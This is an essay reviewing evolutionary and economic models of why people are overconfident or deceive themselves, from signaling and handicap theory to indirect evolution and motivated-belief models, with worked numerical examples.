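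We can't infer how often our ancestors caught liars from experiments on students or recollections of modern lies. Our ancestors lived in small groups, where people knew each other well and a reputation for lying could last for life. Lies would have been more likely to be detected in such groups, but boasts would also have been easier to check against the record, since a hunter can't easily exaggerate his skill to people who have watched him hunt for twenty years.

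### Why anyone would believe a confident person

Steven Gangestad pointed out in *Understanding self-deception demands a co-evolutionary framework* (2011) that the theory leaves out selection on the audience. If people commonly overrate themselves, selection should favor listeners who resist the exaggeration where they can. Listeners in the arms race learned to look for signs of insincerity, and they should next stop treating sincerity as proof that a claim is true. If everyone sincerely claims to be 20% better than they are, listeners can discount the claims accordingly, leaving self-deceivers with false beliefs and no advantage in persuasion.

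People may be unable to stop exaggerating, even when listeners allow for it. Suppose that listeners always subtract 20% from what people claim about themselves. Anyone who describes himself accurately then seems 20% worse than he is, so he has to exaggerate like everyone else to be judged correctly. Overconfidence could persist for this reason even if it no longer misleads listeners on average. It is unclear why the exaggeration stops at that level, and why listeners would pay any attention to confidence at all.

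In *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, which *Psychological Review* accepted in May 2026, the economists Chris Dawson (University of Bath) and David de Meza (London School of Economics) argue that self-deception serves to inform others about real ability. They base this on the handicap principle of the biologists Amotz and Avishag Zahavi, whose classic example is the peacock's tail. A large tail makes it harder to fly and to escape predators, so only a healthy bird can survive with one. A large tail is therefore good evidence of health.

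Overconfidence is a similar burden, and it harms capable people less. A complete novice who thinks he is a superb driver will probably crash, but a near-expert with the same opinion of himself probably won't, as Dawson and de Meza explain in *Why overconfidence so often leads to success in life*. Capable people also gain more from making a good impression. Confidence may get someone a job, but they need ability to keep it and be promoted.

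The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from the paper. Suppose that able people succeed at 60% of difficult tasks and less able people at 40%. Every percentage point by which someone overrates their chances costs them 0.2 units through bad decisions. Being taken for an able person is worth 8 units to someone who really is able and 6 to someone who isn't. If listeners treat everyone at or above a certain level of self-belief as able, the net gains from reaching that level are:

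| Self-belief that listeners require | Net gain to a less able person | Net gain to an able person |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 − 4 = 2 | 8 − 0 = 8 |
| 75% | 6 − 7 = −1 | 8 − 3 = 5 |

If listeners require a self-belief of only 60%, less able people benefit from overrating themselves to reach it too, so listeners can't use self-belief to tell the two groups apart. If listeners require 75%, only able people benefit from reaching it. Able people end up overconfident by 15 points, less able people have accurate beliefs, and listeners judge both groups correctly. Listeners would mistake an able person who accurately believed 60% for a less able one. Any requirement between 70% and 100% works the same way.

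If overrating oneself did no harm, everyone would do it and it would carry no information. For it to be informative, either the harm or the benefits must also differ between the two groups. If a given self-belief harmed both groups equally and a good reputation benefited them equally, the same self-belief would suit both.

The less able are not overconfident in this example, but that is only because it has two groups. Let ability $\theta$ vary continuously, and let $b(\theta)$ be the self-belief of people with ability $\theta$. Each unit of ability that listeners attribute to someone is worth $v$, and overrating oneself by $k$ costs $\tfrac{q}{2}k^2$. If someone of ability $\theta$ had the self-belief typical of ability $t$, listeners would take their ability to be $t$, and their payoff would be

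$$vt - \frac{q}{2}\,\bigl(b(t) - \theta\bigr)^2.$$

Nobody gains by imitating people of another ability if this payoff is highest at $t = \theta$. Setting its derivative to zero there gives $v = q\,k\,b'(\theta)$, where $k = b(\theta) - \theta$ is the person's overconfidence. Since $b'(\theta) = 1 + k'(\theta)$,

$$k'(\theta) = \frac{v}{qk} - 1.$$

Overconfidence is zero for the least able and rises with ability toward $v/q$. Everyone else has to overrate themselves to be judged abler than the people just below them. Listeners know this and discount people's self-beliefs accordingly, so, as de Meza told the University of Bath, "unless you are overconfident, you will be underestimated". People stop exaggerating at the point where the harm from a little more would exceed the gain in reputation.

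In both calculations the person has to hold the belief sincerely. A liar who claims 75% but believes 40% makes no bad decisions, so his claim does him no harm and gives listeners no evidence. Listeners therefore need a way to tell sincere people from liars, and Dawson and de Meza rely on the cues that Trivers described. Their theory explains why a sincere boast is worth hearing, but it is open to the same doubts as Trivers's about whether people can tell that a boast is sincere.

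### Confident talk and cautious behavior

Dawson and de Meza also try to explain loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Loss aversion makes people cautious, so it seems odd for selection to produce it alongside overconfidence. In their account, people display their confidence because it impresses others and keep their caution to themselves because it doesn't. The caution still saves them from some of the bad decisions that overconfidence would cause.

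If caution prevented all the harm from overconfidence, listeners would again have no reason to believe confident talk. Dawson and de Meza argue that caution can't do this, because a person would need a different, precise amount of loss aversion for trading, courtship, business and every other situation. Caution therefore offsets overconfidence only roughly, and enough harm remains to keep confident talk credible.

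In the earlier example, selection can favor caution in each individual, even though caution in everyone increases what able people lose to be recognized as able. If caution reduces the loss from overconfidence from 0.2 to 0.15 units per point, an able person who is the only cautious one loses 2.25 units instead of 3 by holding a self-belief of 75%. If everyone becomes equally cautious, less able people lose only 5.25 units at 75% and gain 6, so that self-belief no longer distinguishes the two groups. The lowest self-belief that does rises from 70% to 80%, and an able person's loss from holding it rises from 2 units to 3. If caution halved the original loss per point, no self-belief up to 100% would deter the less able. Dawson and de Meza claim that people do better with both biases than with neither, but that advantage would have to come from benefits that this simple example leaves out.

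Caution is also easier to hide in some situations than in others. A job candidate can talk boldly in an interview without risking anything. But in a contest like the deer's, the rival soon sees whether a confident animal will fight, and a loss-averse one would back down.

As evidence, Dawson and de Meza offer a new analysis of the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people who do worst on a test overrate their scores the most. Luck affects test scores, and people can't predict their luck. Many of the lowest scorers were unlucky, which makes their predictions look too high, and good luck has the opposite effect among the highest scorers. They reanalyzed a replication with several thousand participants, using a method that allows for randomness in both the scores and the predictions. The University of Bath reports that the pattern reversed, and the most able people were the most overconfident.

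That is what the signaling theory predicts, but Heck, Benjamin and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their survey of chess players. A chess rating summarizes many games, so luck distorts it less than it distorts the score on one short test. But chess players have little ability to signal, because rivals can look up their ratings. The theory would then predict little overconfidence among chess players of any strength, yet most were overconfident.

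Dawson also told the University of Bath that the theory explains why men tend to be more overconfident than women. In his view, women looking for a mate have cared more than men about status and the ability to acquire resources, which are hard to see directly, so men had more reason to signal them. The sex difference fits the theory, but it would also fit any account in which boys receive more encouragement than girls to boast. The relation between overconfidence and ability is a better test, because fewer rival theories predict that more able people overrate themselves more.

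### Bluffing and overconfidence on a network

In the signaling theory, listeners interpret self-belief correctly. The network model of Li and colleagues starts from the opposite assumption, that rivals take every display at face value. Each player has a fixed capability $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, an overconfidence level $\alpha$ that it adds when it judges itself, and a bluffing level $\beta$ that it adds when it displays itself to others. Player $i$ claims a resource from its neighbor $j$ if

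$$\gamma_i + \alpha_i > \gamma_j + \beta_j - \delta.$$

The term $\delta$ is the same for all players. A positive $\delta$ makes them more willing to claim, and fights are common, while a negative one makes them more timid. The payoffs are the same as in Johnson and Fowler's game. After playing all its neighbors, a player compares its total payoff with that of one neighbor chosen at random, and is more likely to copy that neighbor's $\alpha$ and $\beta$ if the neighbor did better.

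Bluffing is useful immediately because it makes rivals withdraw and never leads the bluffer into a fight, so players who bluff little disappear first. The more overconfident players start to do better only when nearly everyone bluffs, and in the end the whole population has high levels of both bluffing and overconfidence.

The inequality shows why overconfidence becomes useful at that point. With $\delta = 0$, a player facing a rival who exaggerates by 0.8 makes the right choice every time if it also overrates itself by 0.8, because the two errors cancel. A player with an accurate view of itself would give up prizes to weaker rivals who bluff. Overconfidence in this model partly corrects for believing rivals' bluffs, and a player who subtracted 0.8 from every rival's display would do just as well without overrating itself.

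The modelers then added a punishment for exposed bluffs. When a player loses a fight, its real capability is revealed, and with probability $p$ its overconfidence and bluffing both fall to the lowest levels in the population. Two types of player then coexist in a shifting balance, one with low levels of both traits and the other with moderate overconfidence and a lot of bluffing. Raising $p$ reduces both traits slightly. Raising $\delta$ reduces them much more, since players have to fight before anyone can expose them. When every loser is punished and $\delta = 1$, overconfidence almost disappears.

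Bluffing always stays at a higher level than overconfidence. It survives punishment better when each player has 8 or 16 neighbors instead of 4, and when a few players have far more connections than the rest. In these unequal networks, punishment works better against overconfidence when fights are frequent.

Stronger players evolve more of both traits. They can often take a resource without a fight and usually win when they do fight, so they rarely suffer the punishment. This resembles Dawson and de Meza's claim that overconfidence harms the able less. But part of the result follows from the model's assumption that a player who loses a fight may drop its illusions at once. Tournament chess players don't seem to learn so quickly from losing.

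The model also treats overconfidence and bluffing as separate traits, which players copy independently. A player who judges itself accurately can bluff as convincingly as a self-deceived one. Overconfidence therefore spreads among bluffers without the advantage Trivers proposed, which is that self-deceived bluffers are more convincing because they are sincere.

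## Biased beliefs that change how opponents behave

A rival may give way to an overconfident agent without overestimating the agent's strength. Suppose a motorist believes that his car would survive any collision. Other drivers who know this will let him go first at a junction, even if they think he is wrong, because they expect him not to brake. A driver with accurate beliefs can't get the same result by threatening to keep going, since everyone expects him to brake at the last moment. The economist Thomas Schelling discussed the value of such commitments in 1960, and later economists asked whether selection could produce them through false beliefs.

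The other drivers can know that the belief is false, as long as they also know that the motorist holds it and will act on it. In Trivers's theory, by contrast, the audience has to be fooled. Johnson and Fowler's model doesn't include the benefit of influencing rivals in this way, because rivals in the model can't see each other's bias.

### Indirect evolution

Selection acts directly on what animals do in the Hawk-Dove game, but in the method economists call indirect evolution, it acts on agents' beliefs or preferences. Each agent chooses what seems best given the payoffs it perceives, but it reproduces, or attracts imitators, according to the payoffs it actually gets. *Misspecified beliefs and the evolution of peer pressure* (2026), which applies the method to people's desire to conform, traces the method's formal version to a 1992 study of reciprocity by Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari and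 a later paper by Güth.

The method assumes that agents adjust to each other quickly, until each believes it is doing the best it can. Beliefs change slowly, and those held by agents who earn more become more common.

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, solved a game of this kind, which appears here with one sign reversed. Two people put in efforts $x$ and $y$, and the first one's real payoff is

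$$x(1 + by - x),$$

where $b$ lies between −1 and 1. If they fish the same crowded lake, $b$ is negative, because each one's effort leaves fewer fish for the other. If they hunt together, $b$ is positive, because each one's effort makes the other's more productive.

An overconfident agent perceives $1+\tau$ in place of 1, so he overrates what his own effort brings in. The effort that seems best to him is $x = (1+\tau+by)/2$. If his rival has accurate beliefs but can see his bias, their efforts settle at

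$$x = \frac{2(1+\tau)+b}{4-b^2}, \qquad y = \frac{2+b(1+\tau)}{4-b^2}.$$

In the lake example with $b = -1/2$, two unbiased fishermen each put in 0.4 units of effort and earn 0.16. If one has a bias of 0.05, his effort rises to 0.427 and the other's falls to 0.393. His extra effort would lower his payoff by 0.0007 if the rival stayed at 0.4, but the rival's lower effort raises it by 0.0014, for a net gain of about 0.0007.

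For the hunters, with $b = 1/2$, the partner responds to extra effort by working harder, which benefits the overconfident hunter. More generally, overconfidence raises the other agent's effort when $b$ is positive and lowers it when $b$ is negative. Each unit of that effort is worth $bx$ to the overconfident agent, so the benefit is proportional to $b^2$ and is positive in both cases. Starting from no bias, the real payoff rises at a rate of $b^2x/(4-b^2)$ per unit of $\tau$, so a little overconfidence helps whenever $b$ isn't zero.

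To find where the bias stops growing, note that the agent's choice makes his real return per unit of effort, $1+by-x$, equal to $x-\tau$. His real payoff is then $x(x-\tau)$, which is highest when $\tau = b^2x/2$. If everyone has the same bias, each puts in $x = (1+\tau)/(2-b)$, and the stable bias is

$$\tau = \frac{b^2}{4-2b-b^2}.$$

This comes to 0.053 for the fishermen and 0.091 for the hunters. Their real payoffs are:

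| | Fishermen ($b=-1/2$) | Hunters ($b=1/2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone unbiased | 0.1600 | 0.4444 |
| First overconfident agent, at his best bias | 0.1607 | 0.4464 |
| His unbiased rival or partner | 0.1543 | 0.4605 |
| Everyone at the stable bias | 0.1551 | 0.4628 |
| Unbiased newcomer among them | 0.1544 | 0.4608 |

In both cases an unbiased newcomer earns less than the residents. Heifetz and colleagues proved the stronger result that the population converges on the stable bias from any starting mix that includes every degree of bias in the allowed range. The fishermen all end up worse off than if none were biased, because they would overfish even without the bias, and it makes them fish more. The hunters all end up better off, because without the bias each would put in too little effort for their common good.

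The first overconfident hunter earns less than his partner, but his bias still spreads because he earns more than the average hunter. While the bias is rare, most unbiased hunters work with each other and earn only 0.4444.

On the lake, the first overconfident fisherman earns less than half a percent more than the others. The advantage is larger when the two agents affect each other more. As $b$ approaches −1, the stable bias approaches 0.2, and as $b$ approaches 1, it approaches 1. An agent with a bias of 1 would perceive the basic return on effort as twice its real value.

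### The survival theorem

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) proved in *What to maximize if you must* that unbiased agents are vulnerable in almost every game of a broad class. In these games, actions must vary continuously, as effort does, and payoffs must change smoothly with them. At the equilibrium, no player can be at the upper or lower limit of their possible actions, and no other equilibrium can be arbitrarily close. The players must also see each other's biases. A bias can be of any kind, as long as it comes in degrees and zero means no bias.

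Under these conditions, for almost every combination of payoffs and type of bias, some degree of bias earns a player more against an unbiased opponent than having no bias would. So if every degree of bias is present at the start and those with higher payoffs always spread faster, the population can't converge on having no bias.

The idea of the proof is already visible on the lake. Let $\pi$ be an agent's real payoff, and let $x(\tau)$ and $y(\tau)$ be the actions that the two players settle on. As the bias increases from zero, the payoff changes at the rate

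$$\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial x}\,x'(0) + \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial y}\,y'(0).$$

The first term, the effect of the agent's own change in behavior, is zero because an unbiased agent is already at the top of its payoff curve, where the curve is flat. The second term, the effect of the rival's response, is almost never zero, because the rival wasn't trying to maximize this agent's payoff. When the fisherman's bias falls from 0.05 to 0.025, his loss from excess effort shrinks by three-quarters, but his benefit from the rival's retreat only halves. For a small enough bias, the rival's response always matters more. If that response hurts an agent with a small positive bias, it would help the agent if the bias were negative instead.

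So selection should seldom leave agents exactly unbiased, but it need not make them overconfident. Suppose two states arm against each other. A rival's weapons make a state's own more useful but also endanger it, so a state with arms $x$ facing a rival with arms $y$ gets a payoff of $x(1+y/2-x) - y$. An overconfident state would arm more and its rival would follow. The rival's extra weapons would do the state more harm through the added danger than good by making its own weapons more useful. The same calculation as before gives a stable bias of −0.18, which means both states are underconfident. Each provokes its rival less, and both end up better off than if they were unbiased.

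The theorem applies to altruism and spite as well as to false beliefs. If fishermen have accurate beliefs but can differ in how much they care about each other's catch, selection makes them spiteful. With $b=-1/2$, each ends up willing to lose one fish to deprive the other of five. Spite commits a fisherman to working too hard, just as overconfidence does. The theory explains why an agent might benefit from a visible commitment, but whether that commitment comes from overconfidence or spite depends on which of the two can vary.

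### When rivals can't see the bias

If the other fisherman can't see the bias, his effort $y$ no longer depends on it. The biased agent's real payoff is then

$$\frac{(1+by)^2 - \tau^2}{4},$$

which is highest at $\tau = 0$ whatever the rival does. If everyone on the lake had a hidden bias of 0.053, an unbiased newcomer would earn 0.1558 to their 0.1551, and accuracy would spread.

Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo reached a similar result in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* (2001), as did Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). Heifetz and colleagues cite both for the finding that maximizing one's real payoff is evolutionarily stable when preferences are completely unobservable. Dekel and his coauthors found that a stable outcome has to be efficient if players can see each other's preferences. If preferences are hidden, it has to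 be a Nash equilibrium of the real game, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own action.

Bias is probably visible in some encounters and hidden in others. Let $q$ be the share of encounters in which the two agents see each other's biases. In Heifetz and colleagues' game, the stable bias becomes

$$\tau = \frac{2qb^2}{8 - 4b - 2b^2 + (1-q)b^3}.$$

On the lake, the bias falls from 0.053 to 0.026 when rivals see it half the time, and to 0.005 when they see it a tenth of the time. It reaches zero only if they never see it. Heifetz and colleagues found that the same formula holds if everyone's bias is always visible but agents spend only a share $q$ of their time with rivals and the rest working alone. Overrating oneself does not change the behavior of a rival who can't see the bias.

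Heifetz and colleagues point out, though, that two people who meet repeatedly can reach the same equilibrium without knowing each other's beliefs, by reacting to each other's past behavior. On the lake, an unbiased fisherman who starts at 0.4 and responds once to an overconfident neighbor's effort is already within 0.001 of where he will end up. The bias should therefore be more useful between neighbors than between strangers who meet once, unless strangers can see confidence in a person's face or manner. Experiments can test whether rivals do notice confidence and back down.

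### Visible confidence in a contest

The theorem doesn't apply to the deer, which can only claim or withdraw and so can't adjust their response slightly. Gannon and Zhang model contests of this kind between players who are equally able and differ only in confidence. Suppose the winner of a contest gets 6 and the loser gets 3, and each loses 2 if both fight. A player who withdraws gets 3, and a player who fights unopposed gets 6.

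If the rival is sure to fight, a player who puts his own chance of winning at $\theta$ fights when

$$6\theta + 3(1-\theta) - 2 > 3,$$

that is, when $\theta$ is above 2/3. Players who are this confident always fight. An accurate player knows that fighting them is worth only 2.5 on average, so when he recognizes one he withdraws and takes 3. The confident player gets 6 from him without a fight, even though neither is the better fighter.

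This advantage shrinks as confident players become common and meet each other. Let $p$ be their share of the population, and let $w$ be the average payoff when two less confident players meet. The two groups earn the same when

$$2.5p + 6(1-p) = 3p + w(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p = \frac{6-w}{6.5-w}.$$

Two less confident players may settle on one fighting and the other withdrawing, and average 4.5, or both may choose at random and average 3. The share of players with $\theta$ above 2/3 is therefore between 75% and 86%. The total share of overconfident players may be higher, since someone who puts his chance at 60% is overconfident too. Everyone earns between 3 and about 3.4, whereas accurate players who always avoided fights with each other could average 4.5.

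Visible overconfidence helps only when the cost of fighting is moderate, which with these prizes means between 1.5 and 3. Below 1.5, accurate players also fight, so their overconfident rivals have no advantage over them. Above 3, even a player certain of victory would rather withdraw, so nobody fights.

Gannon and Zhang find an overconfident majority when players can't see each other's confidence, but this result has a weaker basis. An accurate player is indifferent between fighting and withdrawing when six in seven of his opponents fight, because both then earn 3 on average. Anyone who then puts his chance of winning above 50% prefers to fight, and anyone who puts it lower prefers to withdraw. So if hardly anyone is exactly accurate, about 86% of the population must be overconfident to sustain that rate of fighting.

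But a population made up entirely of accurate players who each fight six times in seven would be just as stable. Everyone earns 3 in either population. Gannon and Zhang write that extremely underconfident players die out, yet by their payoffs a player who never fights also gets 3 at the equilibrium. So hidden overconfidence can survive, but it has no advantage, and it survives only if misjudgment is harmless in itself. Gannon and Zhang add that overconfident players disappear if the harm a player suffers from fighting rises with the square of his error about his own ability.

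### Stubborn rivals and biased learners

Overconfidence can benefit a player whose rivals notice it and respond. Heller and Winter (2020) illustrate this in *Biased-Belief Equilibrium* with two firms that choose how much to produce. The game is the same as the fishermen's with $b = -1$. Firms with accurate beliefs each produce 1/3 and earn 1/9. If one firm wrongly expects its competitor to produce nothing, it produces 1/2, the competitor cuts back to 1/4, and the mistaken firm earns 1/8. Overestimating its own returns by 1/4 would have the same effect.

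Now suppose that every firm expects its competitor to produce 1/3 and ignores any sign to the contrary. A deluded firm that produces 1/2 then earns only 1/12, because its competitor doesn't cut back. The expectation is correct as long as every firm holds it, and it protects those firms against overconfident newcomers. If rivals can evolve this kind of stubbornness, visible overconfidence loses its benefit.

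Heller and Winter also ask which false beliefs about an opponent can be stable. In their model, players may misjudge what the opponent is doing, and a pair of biases is stable only if each is the best response to the other. They find wishful thinking when both players respond to more effort with more effort, and also when both respond with less. A wishful player believes that the opponent is acting more favorably to him than he really is. When one player responds with more effort and the other with less, as in some contests between a favorite and an underdog, the stable bias is pessimism. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, no bias can improve on the ordinary equilibrium payoff. The deer's contest isn't zero-sum, because both lose by fighting, so both can gain when one withdraws.

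All of these results hold when agents are almost certain to recognize a biased opponent, but only some hold when agents are unlikely to.

Another doubt is that the overconfident fisherman should eventually notice his mistake, because his catch always falls short of what he expects. In *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober 2020, revised 2025), agents learn from experience, but some start with a model of the world that excludes the truth. They settle on the belief that best fits the evidence among those their model allows. One such model resembles an illusion of control, since its holders think the outcome depends only on their own actions. They learn a different false belief in each game, and each belief leads them to the action that would be most profitable to commit to against an opponent with accurate beliefs.

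This flexibility matters because the most useful bias varies between games. It was 0.053 on the lake, 0.091 in the hunt and −0.18 in the arms race, so an agent with one fixed bias would have the wrong one in most encounters. He and Libgober identify conditions under which no fixed belief can outperform accurate ones across a range of games, although a flexible but mistaken model can. They also show that biased learners may do badly while they are rare but well once they are common, because they learn different things from each other than from accurate agents. A bias that can't invade an accurate population might therefore persist if it became widespread. Their theory doesn't solve the problem of visibility, because it assumes that agents can always tell which group an opponent belongs to.

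*Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (2025) models exchanges of a shared resource that grows over time. Optimistic reasoning about one's partner spreads when future gains are large and some players consider only their immediate payoff. The players' prior beliefs about each other stay fixed, so the model doesn't cover learning. It is also more about trust in a partner than an inflated view of oneself.

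### Showing a belief without acting on it

Everything so far assumes that agents act on what they believe. Acemoglu and Yildiz (2001), in *Evolution of Perceptions and Play*, argue that evolution gives no reason to expect this. Their main example can be read as a deal between two people. The first can share or grab, and the second can trust him or stay on guard. The first person's payoff comes first in each pair:

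| | Second person trusts | Second person guards |
|---|---|---|
| **First person shares** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **First person grabs** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Grabbing is always better for the first person, so the second stays on guard and each gets 1. But suppose the second person can see that the first mistakenly thinks sharing is always better for himself. The second then trusts him, and each gets 2. So far, the first person benefits from his bias in the same way as the motorist.

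Someone could have the same visible misperception but not act on it. The second person trusts him, so he grabs and gets 3. As people like him become more common, the misperception stops being a reliable sign of sharing, the second person goes back to being on guard, and both get 1 again. The same thing can happen on the lake, where a fisherman who looks overconfident but puts in the effort that is best for him earns 0.1614, slightly more than the 0.1607 earned by one who acts on his bias.

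Acemoglu and Yildiz conclude that false beliefs may persist while behavior becomes effectively rational, because people develop other biases that cancel out the effects of those beliefs. A man might sincerely tell a psychologist that he would win a fight and still avoid it. If so, overconfidence in surveys and experiments may be a poor guide to the decisions that mattered for survival.

Their argument holds only if the link between belief and action can change freely without others seeing the change. The economist Robert Frank has argued that some signs of emotion are hard to fake because they come from automatic reactions. As Heifetz and colleagues recount his argument, a person who could consciously control these reactions might lie without blushing, but would also react more slowly to predators and enemies.

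Heifetz and colleagues model this by letting agents display a bias $m$ that differs from their real bias $\tau$, with a penalty of $c(\tau - m)^2$. Rivals see only the display and infer the agent's real bias from it. In the lake example, with $c = 1$, agents evolve a real bias of 0.042 and display 0.053. With $c = 0.1$, they display about the same amount, but their real bias is only 0.015. The smaller penalty for faking thus removes most of the false belief but leaves the show of confidence, which rivals have learned to discount.

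## Overconfidence that pays by raising effort

The overconfident fisherman works harder than is good for him and gains only because his neighbor cuts back. In several economic models, though, people can benefit from overrating themselves even with no rival or audience. Being more optimistic about their chances may stop them from giving up too soon, help them perform better, or make them happier while they wait for the result.

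### Giving up too soon

*Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2002) starts from the common tendency to put off unpleasant work. Suppose a researcher plans to write a grant application next month. The work is as bad for her as losing 45 units, the grant is worth 100, and her chance of getting it is 60%. Because the work and the grant are both in the future, she discounts both equally, so she compares 60 with 45 and decides to apply. A month later the work is immediate but the grant is still in the future, and she gives anything in the future only 0.6 of its full weight. The application now seems worth 0.6 × 0.6 × 100 = 36, which is less than 45, so she doesn't apply.

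If she believed her chance was 80%, the same calculation would give 48 and she would apply. The false belief gains her 15 units on average, by the standard she used when she made the plan.

In general, let $\beta$ be the weight she gives the future, $\theta$ her chance of success, $V$ the prize and $c$ the cost of the work. In advance, she wants to work if $\theta V > c$, but when the time comes she works only if $\beta\theta V > c$. So she wrongly gives up if her chance is between $c/V$ and $c/(\beta V)$, which in this example is between 45% and 75%. If the cost varies from task to task, she chooses correctly every time only if she believes her chance is $\theta/\beta$. With a true chance of 60%, that means being certain of success. But if her true chance were only 40%, believing it was 80% would lead her to write an application that wasn't worth the work.

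She may also do better by not finding out how good she is. Suppose two-thirds of researchers like her have a 90% chance and the rest have a 60% chance. If she doesn't know which group she is in, she puts her chance at 80%, always applies, and gains 35 on average. If she knows, she applies only when her chance is 90%, and gains 30 on average. Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain why people avoid feedback, or drink before an exam so that a bad result isn't evidence of low ability. She isn't overconfident here, since 80% is the right estimate for someone who doesn't know her group.

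### Forgetting bad news

People usually can't avoid bad news or believe whatever they like. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, they can only make bad news easier to forget, for example by dwelling on praise and avoiding reminders of failure. They also know that they tend to do this.

Suppose the researchers with a 60% chance are the ones who have had a bad review. If our researcher always forgets bad reviews, she can't infer anything from not remembering one. She again puts her chance at 80% and applies. She overestimates her chance by 20 percentage points if she has had a bad review and underestimates it by 10 if she hasn't.

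These errors average out to zero because people in the model allow correctly for their own forgetting, but most people can still be overconfident. If three-quarters of researchers had bad reviews and forgot them, those researchers would overrate themselves by 7.5 points and the rest would underrate themselves by 22.5. In this model, people would overrate themselves on average only if they underestimated how selective their memories are, an assumption Bénabou and Tirole think may be more realistic.

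Forgetting backfires when it makes people distrust good news. Suppose some applications take 50 units of effort instead of 45. A researcher who remembers her reviews accurately and has had no bad ones would value one of these applications at 54 and write it, for an average gain of 40. A researcher who knows that she forgets bad reviews would value it at only 48 and give up. On 45-unit applications, forgetting gains 15 a third of the time, or 5 on average. On 50-unit applications, it loses 40 two-thirds of the time, or about 27 on average. Forgetting therefore does more harm than good if more than about one application in six takes 50 units.

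She will keep forgetting bad reviews anyway, because once she has had one, forgetting it can only help her. The harm comes when she has had none, because she can't be sure she hasn't forgotten one. Bénabou and Tirole compare this to a ruler whose courtiers dare not bring him bad news, so he can't trust good news either. To avoid the problem, she would have to commit in advance to remembering bad reviews, as Darwin did by immediately writing down any fact that went against his theories.

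Under other conditions, the same person could settle into either honesty with herself or denial. If she usually acknowledges bad news, she trusts a clean record, so hiding one bad review from herself would make her very overconfident. Hiding a review is less risky if she usually hides bad news, because she already discounts a clean record.

Confidence can also reduce effort. A student who only needs to pass an exam may not study if she thinks she is brilliant. She would do better to underrate herself, which psychologists call defensive pessimism. Bénabou and Tirole suggest using such cases to test their theory, since people who overrate themselves to feel good or to impress others would have no reason to stop when they only need to pass.

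### Confidence that improves performance

The researcher's confidence makes her apply but doesn't improve her application. In *Confidence-Enhanced Performance*, Compte and Postlewaite (2004) assume that confidence also improves performance. Their example is a lawyer who is less likely to persuade a jury if she is anxious. She is more confident the more often she remembers winning, and she leaves out some losses that she has explained away, perhaps by blaming an unusual jury.

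Let $\phi$ be the share of cases that she remembers winning, and let her actual chance of winning be $0.4 + 0.2\phi$. These numbers are only an illustration. If she remembers every case, her record and her chance both settle at 50%. Winning is worth 100, and taking a case costs her anything from 0 to 100 with equal likelihood. She takes a case if $100\phi$ is more than the cost. The results in the long run are:

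| Losses she explains away | Wins she remembers | Cases she really wins | Average gain per case offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 12.5 |
| 43% | 67% | 53% | 13.3 |
| 74% | 83% | 57% | 12.5 |
| 85% | 90% | 58% | 11.7 |

A little bias helps because it improves her chances in every case she takes. If $\phi$ rises from 50% to 51%, performing better gains her about 0.1 units per case offered. She also takes a few cases with a slight expected loss, but this loses her only about 0.003 units. As the bias grows, she takes more bad cases and worse ones, so the loss grows faster than the gain. The second row shows the best bias in this example.

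The bias also depends on ambiguous feedback. Compte and Postlewaite point out that someone who sets his watch fast to avoid being late soon learns to subtract the extra minutes, while the lawyer can always find some excuse for a loss. Tournament chess players get much clearer feedback than a lawyer does, yet most still overrate themselves, so the bias may survive with less ambiguity than this argument suggests.

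The lawyer would do better still, gaining 18 per case offered, if she felt certain of winning in court but used the true odds to choose her cases. Compte and Postlewaite reply that working out the true odds might remind her of her losses and weaken her confidence. Their argument for a false belief, rather than just a confident feeling, depends on people being unable to fully separate the two.

### The pleasure of hope

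In *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005), overconfidence never improves results, but people benefit from it because they enjoy looking forward to success. Brunnermeier and Parker measure well-being by averaging how people feel over time, so hope counts as well as the outcome.

To see why some optimism is then best, consider a woman who can bet at even odds with a 60% chance of winning. Let her satisfaction be 1,000 times the natural logarithm of her wealth, which means that doubling her money pleases her equally whether she is rich or poor. If she puts her chance at $p$, the best stake seems to her to be a fraction $2p-1$ of her wealth. With accurate beliefs she stakes 20%. Optimism changes her satisfaction as follows:

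| Believed chance | Share of wealth staked | Added by hope | Lost from the outcome | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 22% | 4.3 | 0.2 | 4.1 |
| 62% | 24% | 8.9 | 0.8 | 8.1 |
| 82% | 64% | 202 | 132 | 70 |
| 90% | 80% | 348 | 311 | 37 |

When her bias doubles from one point to two, the pleasure of hope roughly doubles but the loss quadruples. As with the fisherman's effort, a small departure from the best choice does little harm. Economists call the gain first-order and the loss second-order. In this example she is happiest when she believes her chance is about 82%.

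The theory predicts that people will be most optimistic when a false belief has little effect on what they do. The chess survey, which had nothing at stake, fits this prediction. Brunnermeier and Parker also point out that weather forecasters and the people who set published betting odds make very accurate predictions. Brunnermeier and Parker assume that the bias arises unconsciously and that people can't detect it in themselves.

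### Whether selection would favor these beliefs

These models show why a person might be better off with a false belief, but selection favors the belief only if it leads to more offspring. Bénabou and Tirole don't claim that it does. They call inborn optimism a "rather problematic" explanation, because overconfidence varies between tasks and many people underrate themselves. They do suggest that selection might have made people enjoy a high opinion of themselves because overconfident people explore, forage and fight in ways that benefit the species. But a benefit to the species doesn't explain why the trait would spread among individuals, just as it doesn't explain why snakes wrestle without using their fangs.

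It is also unclear why selection would compensate for impatience or laziness with a false belief instead of removing the impatience or laziness itself. Compte and Postlewaite summarize an answer that Michael Waldman proposed in 1994. In his model, people inherit a dislike of effort and an inflated view of their ability as separate traits. Those with neither trait leave the most offspring, but those with both can do nearly as well because the traits offset each other.

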